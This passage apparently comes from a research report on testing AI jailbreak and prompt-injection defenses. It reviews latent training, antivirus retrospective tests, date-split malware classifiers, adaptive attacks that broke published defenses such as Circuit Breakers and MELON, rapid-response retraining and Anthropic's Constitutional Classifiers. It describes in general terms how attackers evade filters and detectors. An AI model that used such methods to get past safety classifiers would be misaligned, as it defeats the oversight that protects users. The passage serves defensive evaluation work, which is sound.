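Yu and colleagues' refusal-feature training teaches a model to refuse even when the refusal feature is missing. If CodeChameleon worked mainly by removing that feature, this training should have reduced its score much more. On Qwen, the same training cut GCG's score from 49.9 to 6.2. Chen and colleagues' method did far better against CodeChameleon, apparently because some of its disturbances made the model answer in code. But they acknowledge that their disturbances also cover only a limited area around the model's normal activations, while real jailbreaks may produce more complicated changes.

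Some failures may involve no unusual activations. If an attacker splits a harmful project into innocent questions, the model may process each one exactly as it would for an honest user. It may do the same when an attacker has a convincing pretext, like the supposed supplier in Young's test prompts. Training the model to refuse in those states would also make it refuse honest users. Preventing such failures requires information outside the prompt, such as the user's other requests or proof of identity.

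Latent training also requires designers to know the right output for each training example. It can prepare a model for an unknown trigger of a known kind of harm. But if the designers mistake a harmful answer for a good one, it will teach the model to give that answer even when its activations are disturbed.

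## Frozen defenses tested on attacks that appeared later

The jailbreaks used to test latent training were absent from the training data but well known to the researchers. Testing a frozen defense on attacks that first appeared after it was frozen ensures that its designers couldn't have known them when they built it. Most of these attacks come from people trying to steal money or data, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what an unforeseen attack might look like. Antivirus testers used this method for more than a decade.

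### Antivirus products without their updates

Antivirus software recognizes known malware (programs written to do harm) by signatures, which are patterns taken from particular files. To catch new malware, it relies on heuristics, general rules about what malicious files tend to contain. Many products also have a behavior blocker, which watches programs as they run and stops those that do something suspicious. Vendors issue new signatures daily or even hourly, so a test that allows updates partly measures how fast the vendors work. The testing lab AV-Comparatives removed this advantage. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) describes one round:

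1. Freeze 13 products with the signatures they had on 7 March 2014.
2. Collect 1,200 malware samples that first appeared shortly after that date and spread widely, keeping only one sample of each variant.
3. Disconnect the products from the internet and have them scan the samples.
4. Run every sample that a product's scan missed, to see whether its behavior blocker stops it.

The table shows seven of the 13 products. The false alarms come from a separate test on harmless files.

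| Product | Blocked | Left to the user | Missed | Score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 1,180 | 0 | 20 | 98% | 3 |
| Kaspersky | 1,150 | 21 | 29 | 97% | 9 |
| ESET | 1,078 | 0 | 122 | 90% | 1 |
| eScan | 851 | 348 | 1 | 85% | 4 |
| AVG | 795 | 191 | 214 | 74% | 9 |
| Fortinet | 786 | 0 | 414 | 66% | 2 |
| AhnLab | 687 | 0 | 513 | 57% | 16 |

When a product asked the user whether to allow a program, AV-Comparatives gave it half credit. The score for eScan is therefore

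(851 + 348 / 2) / 1,200 = 85%

A user who always answered correctly would have been safe from all but one of the samples, a better result than Bitdefender's. A user who always clicked "allow" would have been safe from 71% of them.

A year later, in AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), scores on 1,463 new samples ranged from 47% to 99%. The same seven products had the highest scores in both years, so the 2014 results would have been a fair guide for buyers. The scores were less stable, with Microsoft's falling from 75% to 53% and Lavasoft's from 73% to 53%.

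The length of the waiting period affects the scores even more. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test February 2011* (2011) used 9,177 samples collected over nine days, and the products' scans detected between 23% and 61% of them. The lab's *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) used 4,138 samples collected over about one day, and the scans detected between 47% and 95%. Bitdefender's detection rate rose from 35% to 82%, and Microsoft's from 36% to 77%. AV-Comparatives attributes the increase to the shorter period and to a new rule of using one sample per variant. Without that rule, a variant with a thousand nearly identical copies counts a thousand times.

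AV-Comparatives pointed out in 2011 that malware doesn't become widespread if products block it from the start, so a collection of widespread malware contains too many samples that got past existing products. Collections of jailbreaks probably have the same bias, because people share the prompts that worked.

### The penalty for false alarms

A vendor can raise its product's score on new malware by making it flag more programs. David Harley, who worked for the antivirus company ESET, complained on the company's blog, WeLiveSecurity, that some products came close to treating every program as suspicious. Many flagged nearly any compressed program, although legitimate developers compress their programs too. ESET had an interest in making this complaint, since it had just done well in a test that penalized false alarms.

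AV-Comparatives lowered the awards of products that flagged too many harmless files. In February 2011, G DATA detected the most malware, 61%, but was placed in the second group because it raised 18 false alarms. Avira detected 59% with nine false alarms and was placed in the first. Qihoo and eScan both detected 34%, but Qihoo raised 104 false alarms to eScan's three and was not placed in any group. Two years earlier, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009), Avira had the highest detection rate of 16 products but lost the top award because of false alarms, and five other products also dropped a grade.

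These penalties depend on cutoffs that the lab chose. It defined "many" false alarms as more than 15 in February 2011 and more than 10 in 2015. The cost formula in the ASVspoof 5 contest makes the same trade-off explicit.

### Why the series ended

By the 2010s, many antivirus products looked up unfamiliar files on the vendor's servers. Vendors objected to a test that cut this connection, because it measured a weaker product than the one most customers used. But the lab could not have frozen the products with the connection on, because vendors would have updated their servers to detect the new malware during the weeks of testing. Outside testers face the same difficulty with a chatbot whose developer can change its filters at any time.

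AV-Comparatives called the vendors' objection "a marketing excuse". It noted that many companies switch off the cloud connection and that the cloud often recognizes only malware already on a list. In June 2012, three months after the freeze, some products that relied heavily on the cloud still failed to detect many of the samples.

Vendors could also decline to take part, and in later years the lab ran the test only if enough of them signed up. Eight vendors, including McAfee, Symantec and Trend Micro, stayed out of the February 2011 report. If vendors that expected poor results were the most likely to stay out, the published scores make the industry look better than it was.

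*Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, AV-Comparatives' list of the series, ends with 2015. In its *Archive of AV-C Tests/Reviews 2004-2024*, the lab explains that it dropped these tests because interest had declined and other tests partly covered the same abilities. Those other tests use products with their updates and cloud connections, so they measure the protection customers get but can't show whether a product could already detect new malware or was quickly updated to do so.

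### Malware from before and after the deadline

A score on later malware is hard to interpret without a score on earlier malware, because a product that detects 60% of new samples may have detected only 65% of the old ones. The magazine and testing lab Virus Bulletin therefore introduced a test that measured both, described in *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009). It used one set of samples from each of the three weeks before the deadline for vendors to submit their products, and a fourth set from the week after. Hawes predicted that detection rates would decline slightly over the first three weeks and drop more sharply in the fourth. Trials roughly followed this pattern, although many products did worse on the oldest samples than on those from the last week before the deadline.

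In later rounds, the lab used samples from the ten days before and the ten days after the freeze. The table gives detection rates for two products, from Virus Bulletin (2016), Grooten (2017, in *VB100 Comparative Review*) and Virus Bulletin (2017). The 2017 figures are for one of the two operating systems tested.

| Product and round | Before the freeze | Days 1–5 after | Days 6–10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
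| Bitdefender, April 2016 | 87.4% | 68.9% | 67.9% |
| Bitdefender, April 2017 | 93.9% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Bitdefender, June 2017 | 92.5% | 73.6% | 51.5% |
| TrustPort, April 2016 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| TrustPort, April 2017 | 98.5% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| TrustPort, June 2017 | 97.4% | 82.5% | 66.6% |

Grooten warns against comparing the April 2017 scores with earlier ones, because the lab had changed how it selected samples and ran the test. But the two rounds in 2017 were only two months apart, and Bitdefender lost about 3 points after the freeze in one and 30 in the other, most likely because different malware was circulating. Testing with one freeze date therefore gives only one observation, however many files the tester collects. Hawes had advised readers to wait for patterns over several rounds.

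Some of the drop after the freeze may also come from losing access to the cloud rather than from the novelty of the malware. In 2017, the lab scanned the older samples with the products online and the newer ones with the products offline. Scanning the older samples offline as well would have separated the two effects.

In April 2016, PC Pitstop was the only product with results from before and after the freeze whose average detection rate did not fall. It also flagged 101 harmless files. Five products from four vendors, including Bitdefender, detected exactly 67.87% of the samples from days 6 to 10, which suggests that they shared a scanning engine. Counting them as five independent defenses would overstate the evidence.

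Virus Bulletin has also retired its test, saying in its *VB100 methodology* that the test had gradually become less relevant and that its combined score was hard to interpret.

### Malware classifiers that trained on the future

If researchers know when each attack first appeared, they can simulate a freeze date by training a defense on older attacks and testing it on newer ones, without waiting for new attacks. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) did this in *TESSERACT* to test whether malware classifiers were as good as published scores of up to 0.99 implied. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

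Those scores are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Pendlebury and colleagues first tested two well-known classifiers with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes apps from 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then trained both on the 2014 apps and tested them on the later ones.

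| Classifier | F1, dates mixed | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid scored low mostly because it missed malware. Over the two years, its precision averaged 0.77 but its recall only 0.20, which gives an F1 of about 0.32. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and mixing the dates puts some members of nearly every family into the training data. In 2015, a classifier in real use would have had to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

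The researchers set three rules for such tests. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, because otherwise a classifier can succeed by recognizing old software. The share of malware in the test must match the share that users encounter.

The share of malware in a test affects F1 because precision depends on it. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 45, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same classifier catches 720 and wrongly flags 5, for an F1 of 0.89. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

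To compare classifiers over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each month and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT:

AUT = (sum of the averages of each pair of neighboring months) / (number of months − 1)

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have neighboring averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the AUT, which is the mean of those averages, is 0.6. A classifier that stays at 0.6 has the same AUT, but an operator who retrains every two months would prefer the first one because it scores higher in those months, so the monthly curve is worth publishing too. Of the three classifiers tested over 24 months, the one based on deep learning had the highest AUT, at 0.64, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. MaMaDroid did worst, even though a buyer who relied on the original papers would have chosen it.

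Regular updates recovered much of the loss. Each month, the researchers labeled the 1% of apps that the classifier was least sure about and retrained it, which raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. This took 709 labels over two years, or about nine days' work for an average company, which an earlier study estimated could label 80 apps a day. Labeling all 71,988 apps raised the AUT to 0.82, still below the 0.91 from cross-validation. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), likewise concludes that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

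Later studies confirm the decline, but its size varies. In *LAMDA* (2025), detectors did well on apps from the same period as their training data and much worse as the gap in time grew. But the same detectors' scores changed only modestly from year to year on an older collection covering 2012 to 2018. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that detectors using several kinds of information about each app outperformed those using only one, but their performance still clearly declined over time.

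Classifiers can also fail on later apps from families they were trained on. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested two classifiers that identify an app's family, using only families that also appeared in the training period. Both did far worse on later apps than in a test with mixed dates. One of them, trained on apps from before 2020, identified the right family for 11.5% of the later apps. The known families had evidently changed enough to cause these errors.

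### Whether new jailbreaks recombine old ones

Most published jailbreaks have a date, so an evaluator can sort them into earlier and later ones, as Pendlebury and colleagues did with Android apps. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied 32 attack papers published over two years. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks". If they are right, designers can prepare for future attacks by training on combinations of techniques they already know.

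An automated process extracted the skills used in the attacks and compressed them into a dictionary of basic skills, which language models then described in plain words. Methods of this kind approximate each item as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries. As an invented example, a new jailbreak might come out as

attack ≈ 0.7 × role-play + 0.4 × encoded text

with a weight of zero on every other skill. If a few earlier skills reproduce an attack closely, it is a recombination. If much of the attack is left over, it contains something new. Dabas and colleagues report that small combinations of earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

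They then built ASCoT, a method that trains models on varied combinations of skills instead of individual attacks. It substantially improved models' resistance to unseen jailbreaks, including those spread over several messages, and the models still refused few harmless requests. The improvement depended on covering more skills, not just adding more data.

A defense's performance on unseen jailbreaks also depends on which known attacks its training draws from. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defense on combinations of basic operations from two or three of five known jailbreak methods. The defense did especially well against unseen jailbreaks when the operations came from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack, and less well when they came from PAIR and FlipAttack. A designer could not have been sure beforehand which methods would give better results.

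The recombination of old skills in past jailbreaks is evidence that the next attack will also reuse them. But the pattern comes from a period when recombining old skills was enough to defeat most models, so attackers had little reason to invent new ones. A defense that blocks recombinations would give them a reason, just as better text filters led spammers to put their messages in pictures. The 32 papers also come from researchers who build on one another's methods, and attackers who keep their methods secret may work differently.

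Explaining an attack afterward is easier than preparing for it. In hindsight, picture spam only combined an advertisement with an attached image, but it got past text filters. A dictionary of 50 skills allows 20,825 combinations of two or three, and each combination allows countless prompts. Training on a varied sample of them may work, but only testing the trained model can show whether it does. *AndroTruth* gives reason for caution, because its classifiers failed on new members of families they had been trained on.

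In a date split, the freeze also has to apply to the training data of every language model involved. If a model that helps build the dictionary or the defense was trained on text written after the freeze date, that text may describe the "future" attacks. The most convincing test of ASCoT would be to freeze a model trained with it and try the jailbreaks that people publish over the following year, including any aimed at that model.

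### Repair after the first example

Some researchers doubt that designers can foresee attacks well enough and would put more effort into repair. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, note that attackers have publicly broken advanced defenses within hours of their release. They propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears. To measure how well this can work, they built a benchmark with six known jailbreak strategies and three chatbots, each protected by a classifier that reads the user's prompt first. Their best method works as follows:

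1. Give the developer one successful example of each strategy.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the classifier on the imitations and on harmless prompts from ordinary users.
4. Test it on new prompts from the same strategy, and on a variant of the strategy that it has not seen.

A variant might use a different code to disguise the request. On average, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants. Without the imitations, attacks from the two sets together succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.3% when the developer used all the imitations. Blocking prompts that match certain text patterns, which needs fewer resources, worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the variants.

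The retrained classifier refused few additional harmless prompts. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to it. The false positive rate could be higher among other users, as with the prompt-attack detectors that flagged ordinary emails.

These reductions are relative, and an attacker can try many times. If a jailbreak originally succeeded in half of attempts, a 93.6% reduction would lower its success rate to 3.2%. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would then have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also wrote the variants themselves, so the test doesn't include attackers who study the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may find ways around it.

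Even a perfect repair comes after at least one success. The harm done in the meantime is roughly

harm = successful attacks per day × days until repair × harm per success

Fast repair is good enough when each harmful answer does little damage. If 50 people a day get a chatbot to write insults and the developer needs two days to respond, the result is 100 insulting messages. But if a single answer gives someone the missing step in making a weapon, that person still has the answer after the developer blocks the request two days later. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response alone may be inadequate where one harmful output can directly cause substantial harm.

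People disagree mainly about how often that condition holds. Fast repair looks better if a dangerous project requires many conversations over weeks, which gives the developer time to notice, or if people first try new jailbreaks on minor requests, such as getting the model to swear, which warns the developer. It looks worse if an attacker keeps a jailbreak private and uses it once. The benchmark also assumes that the developer can recognize harmful answers after the model has given them, but the developer can't learn from attacks that go unnoticed. And once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot repair other people's copies. In such cases the defense has to work the first time, so some developers schedule red-team exercises before a product's release as well as after it.

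## Published defenses retested by attackers who knew the design

Most jailbreaks published after a freeze date target chatbots in general, not one particular defense. Once designers publish a defense, however, attackers can study how it works before choosing an attack. Researchers call such an attack adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then repair the defense, the attacker has to study the new version and try again.

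Knowing the defense helps an attacker because they can use a different method for each target. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a defense on each input by the attack that works best on that input. They also point out that a designer has to show there is no way past the defense, since an attacker needs only one.

### Retests of image defenses

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors of maliciously altered pictures from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew how it had been trained but had no copy, and one who knew everything about it. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of the pictures altered by the unaware attacker. The fully informed attacker evaded it every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. This attacker evaded all ten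 detectors, although some required slightly larger changes.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them hid the signal that attack programs follow when searching for damaging changes to a picture. The damaging changes still existed, but the original tests had missed them. The retest broke six of these seven defenses completely and the other partly. The two that held up used adversarial training, but classified only 47% and 15% of the attacked pictures correctly. The study left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs.

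Designers responded by testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers retested 13 defenses from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defenses added no protection. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

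Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random, but they reported every defense they picked. Nearly all had passed an adaptive test run by their designers. Many of those tests reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense, without adjusting it to the new one.

### Twelve language-model defenses

Researchers who defend language models mostly went back to testing their defenses on fixed collections of attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) retested eight defenses for AI agents and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates above 50%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defenses. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and published the work at the USENIX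 Security conference in 2026.

The 12 defenses cover four approaches:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text or markers to the model's input.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on these designs would certainly have failed in most of the chosen tests, because the text arrives too late to change the plan. Such designs suit only some tasks, but because they were left out, the failure of all 12 defenses does not show that every kind of defense fails.

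For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. Some attacks needed a full copy of the model, while others used only its outputs. The researchers gave one program the designers' published description of the defense, and it learned from repeated attempts, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item. Another program had a language model propose and revise attacks, with up to 800 queries per test item. Against detectors, it also received the detector's confidence score after each query. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled too.

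The learning program succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also always bypassed Data Sentinel, although the designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and the search program raised it to 96%.

The table covers the other seven defenses, which the researchers tested on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters prompt injections while working for a user. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

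| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
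| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A designer who tested a defense with that template on that model would have measured perfect protection even if the defense did nothing.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place. Some defenses did better on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting lowered the search program's success rate there from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of tasks completed, and a gap that large on 80 cases is unlikely to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also overcome the defenses on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

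On the model Llama-3.3-70B, the search program got past MELON 76% of the time without being told how the defense worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret therefore protected MELON only a little.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Nobody told the entrants which model they faced or whether it had a defense, but they could see what the agent did after each attempt. Each challenge was beaten by at least one entrant.

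People collectively succeeded on all 29 cases that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each case while the program ran once. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

### Circuit Breakers and the hope of generalizing

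Circuit Breakers is the most informative of the 12 for judging protection against unforeseen attacks, because its designers built it for that purpose. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) called it "attack-agnostic" in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Like latent adversarial training, it works on a model's activations. It is meant to disrupt the internal states that accompany a harmful answer, so that the model cannot finish the answer whatever the prompt.

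Let a be the original model's activations on a harmful answer and a′ those of the model in training. Let b and b′ be the same for harmless text. Training minimizes

loss = c₁ × max(0, cos(a, a′)) + c₂ × ‖b − b′‖

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a harmful answer originally produces activations of 3 and 4. If the new model produces 4 and 3, the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, so the penalty is high. If it produces 4 and −3, the cosine is 0 and there is no penalty. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training, which starts with only the first term and ends with both terms weighted equally.

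Zou and colleagues tested the defense on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B, with almost no loss on general tests. They did not train on particular attacks, but they used a fixed set of attacks to choose the method's settings.

About a month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of these tests, in which the attacker alters the embeddings directly. The attack's original success rates were 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. Improving the search raised them to 51.7% and 57.2%. Generating 20 responses to each request, and counting a success if any was harmful, then raised both to 100%. About half of the total increase came from allowing more responses.

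Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that this attacker is unrealistically strong for a model whose weights are private, since users cannot alter embeddings. The same attack also succeeded every time against three models without the defense. But an attacker who can change the embeddings without limit should always succeed, so the original search's 9.6% success rate was a sign that it was too weak.

People also got past circuit breakers in ordinary conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether experienced red-teamers could get models to comply with 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked on each request, with 30 minutes apiece. They succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with related methods. Zou and colleagues had measured a 0% success rate on Cygnet for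 every attack that used only text prompts.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. Across all the defenses they tested, about 92% of the successful attacks took more than one message, whereas Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-message conversations. The retest shows that the original claim was too narrow for a chatbot, whose users can send more than one message, but it does not refute that claim. Automated tests were also a poor guide to which model was safer. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than the basic version of Circuit Breakers, but human attackers succeeded against it more often.

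Nasr and colleagues reached their 100% success rate in 2025 with text prompts, without altering embeddings. But their program evaluated its attempts using the model's output probabilities, which an ordinary chat user cannot see.

Nasr and colleagues group Circuit Breakers with StruQ and MetaSecAlign as defenses trained against existing attacks, and conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalize. This explanation fits Circuit Breakers less well, because it was trained on harmful answers rather than particular attacks. Its training may instead have covered too few of the internal states that lead to harm, as Hu and colleagues argued about latent training. An experiment by Zou and colleagues supports this. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how closely they resembled the trained category.

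### How the number of tries changes the result

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many tries the attacker had. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the effect of the number of tries with a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each scenario, one language model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker sees every response and can try up to 15 times, while the defending model starts afresh each time. Each of three attacking models faced each of three defending models five times per scenario, for 945 contests in total.

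| Defending model | Success on the first try | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The summary on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the work, gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 tries. Success rates were still rising at the fifteenth try, so allowing more tries would probably have produced higher figures.

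Repetition alone could explain much of the increase, because an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. To test this, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts. It won none of 36 contests, while an attacker that could see them won 13 of 36 under the same limit. In those scenarios, at least, the attacker's ability to learn from failure explained the difference.

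The same study shows why recorded attacks are a weak test of a new defense. Jain and colleagues replayed the attacks from 62 successful contests. The attacks worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they were developed on, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. Someone who tested a new model only with attacks recorded on an older one could easily mistake the lower success rate for better security.

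In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defending model had no memory of earlier attempts and 31.5% when it did. Evaluators therefore need to report what memory each side had, as well as the number of tries.

Counting tries is not enough to compare different kinds of attack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of tools for testing language models, records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the amount of computation. It also separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling responses to it, because some attacks spend nearly everything on one and some on the other. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) calculates the computation step by step. When an attacking model rewrites a prompt, the extra cost is

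operations = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters that processes 500 tokens therefore adds about 7 trillion operations to each attempt.

### Whether raising the attacker's costs counts as protection

Critics of such retests can object that few real attackers have nearly unlimited computing power or a full description of the defense. Attackers also pay for queries and risk discovery if they send too many suspicious ones. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives these reasons for allowing every attack in a comparison the same number of queries. A defense that fails against fully informed attackers may still stop weaker ones, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether this is true of image defenses.

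Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as in cryptography, where that amount may be more than anyone can perform. But they do not count a defense as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defense is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues do agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

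A defense that forces attackers to make more queries is more useful if the operator can see those queries. In the AgentDojo tests on Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defense and 46 with PIGuard, excluding failed searches. If a company closes accounts after 20 suspicious queries, that increase could stop many attackers, at least until they open more accounts. The retest examined each defense in isolation, so it did not measure this benefit.

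The extra effort matters much less when attackers can practice on their own copy of a defense, because the company never sees their failed attempts. It also matters less when one person can find an attack and share it with thousands of others. Sharing would probably often work, since saved attacks in the replay experiment succeeded two-thirds of the time against the same model. A company might block a shared attack quickly once it notices it, as Peng and colleagues propose.

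### What a retest can establish

A retest gives only a lower bound on a defense's vulnerability, because a better attack may exist. If a program gets past PIGuard in 71% of test cases, a better attacker with the same access should do at least as well on those cases. A low success rate is also only a lower bound. If an attack fails on all 300 randomly chosen requests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than about 1% of the time on such requests, but a different attack could succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues therefore write that a good evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

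Surviving a retest is evidence that a defense works, and the evidence is stronger when the attackers are skilled, have plenty of time and gain something by succeeding. Designers testing their own defenses usually meet these conditions less well than outsiders do, which may partly explain why so many defenses passed their designers' tests and failed later ones. A mathematical proof, or a design that keeps untrusted text away from an agent's decisions, gives a different kind of support because it covers every attack within its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of.

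Most of the successful attacks in these studies were of known kinds. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those their search program found, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only techniques that other researchers had already published. This fits the hypothesis of Dabas and colleagues that new jailbreaks largely recombine old skills. The defenses therefore failed against attacks their designers could have tried, so there is little reason to expect them to withstand a completely new one.

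Adaptive tests matter less for accidental failures, such as a chatbot misreading an ordinary medical question, because a company can measure these by sampling normal use. Testing for the worst case can even lead an evaluator to choose the wrong system, since adversarial training made image classifiers worse on random distortions. Evaluators also don't need an attacker to find failures like those of prompt-attack detectors on unfamiliar datasets.

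Fixed attacks are also a reasonable way to test a defense against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet and give up if those don't work. On Gemini, PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, so it may protect well against such people. A company still has to decide whether it expects other kinds of attackers, and whether the protection is worth an agent that completes half as many tasks.

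## Red-teaming Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers before and after release

The researchers who retested published defenses attacked finished designs. But a company that runs a chatbot keeps changing its defenses, often because a red team (people or programs assigned to make a defense fail) has found a weakness. By the time the company publishes the results, its customers may be using a different version from the one the red team tested.

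Anthropic has published such results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter both the requests people send to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and Claude's answers. They are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Training from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first versions. The designers start with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifiers should allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Training then takes four steps:

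1. A language model trained to help with any request writes requests in every category on the list, along with answers to them.
2. Programs translate and reword these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The designers add harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.
4. Two classifiers learn from the combined examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears and cuts it off if the predicted harm passes a threshold.

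The method could stop unfamiliar jailbreaks because the second classifier checks answers for harmful content, whatever prompt produced them. But the method covers only the harms named in the rules, and the rewriting in step 2 relies on jailbreaks the designers already know.

### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as methods that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reason that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who gets good advice on only some of them will probably fail.

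They illustrate this with a simple model. A novice has a 95% chance of completing a step with advice as detailed as an unguarded chatbot's, and a 50% chance with half the detail. Suppose the classifiers let full detail through on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, which is a pessimistic reading of the best red-teamer's results. The chance of completing each step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

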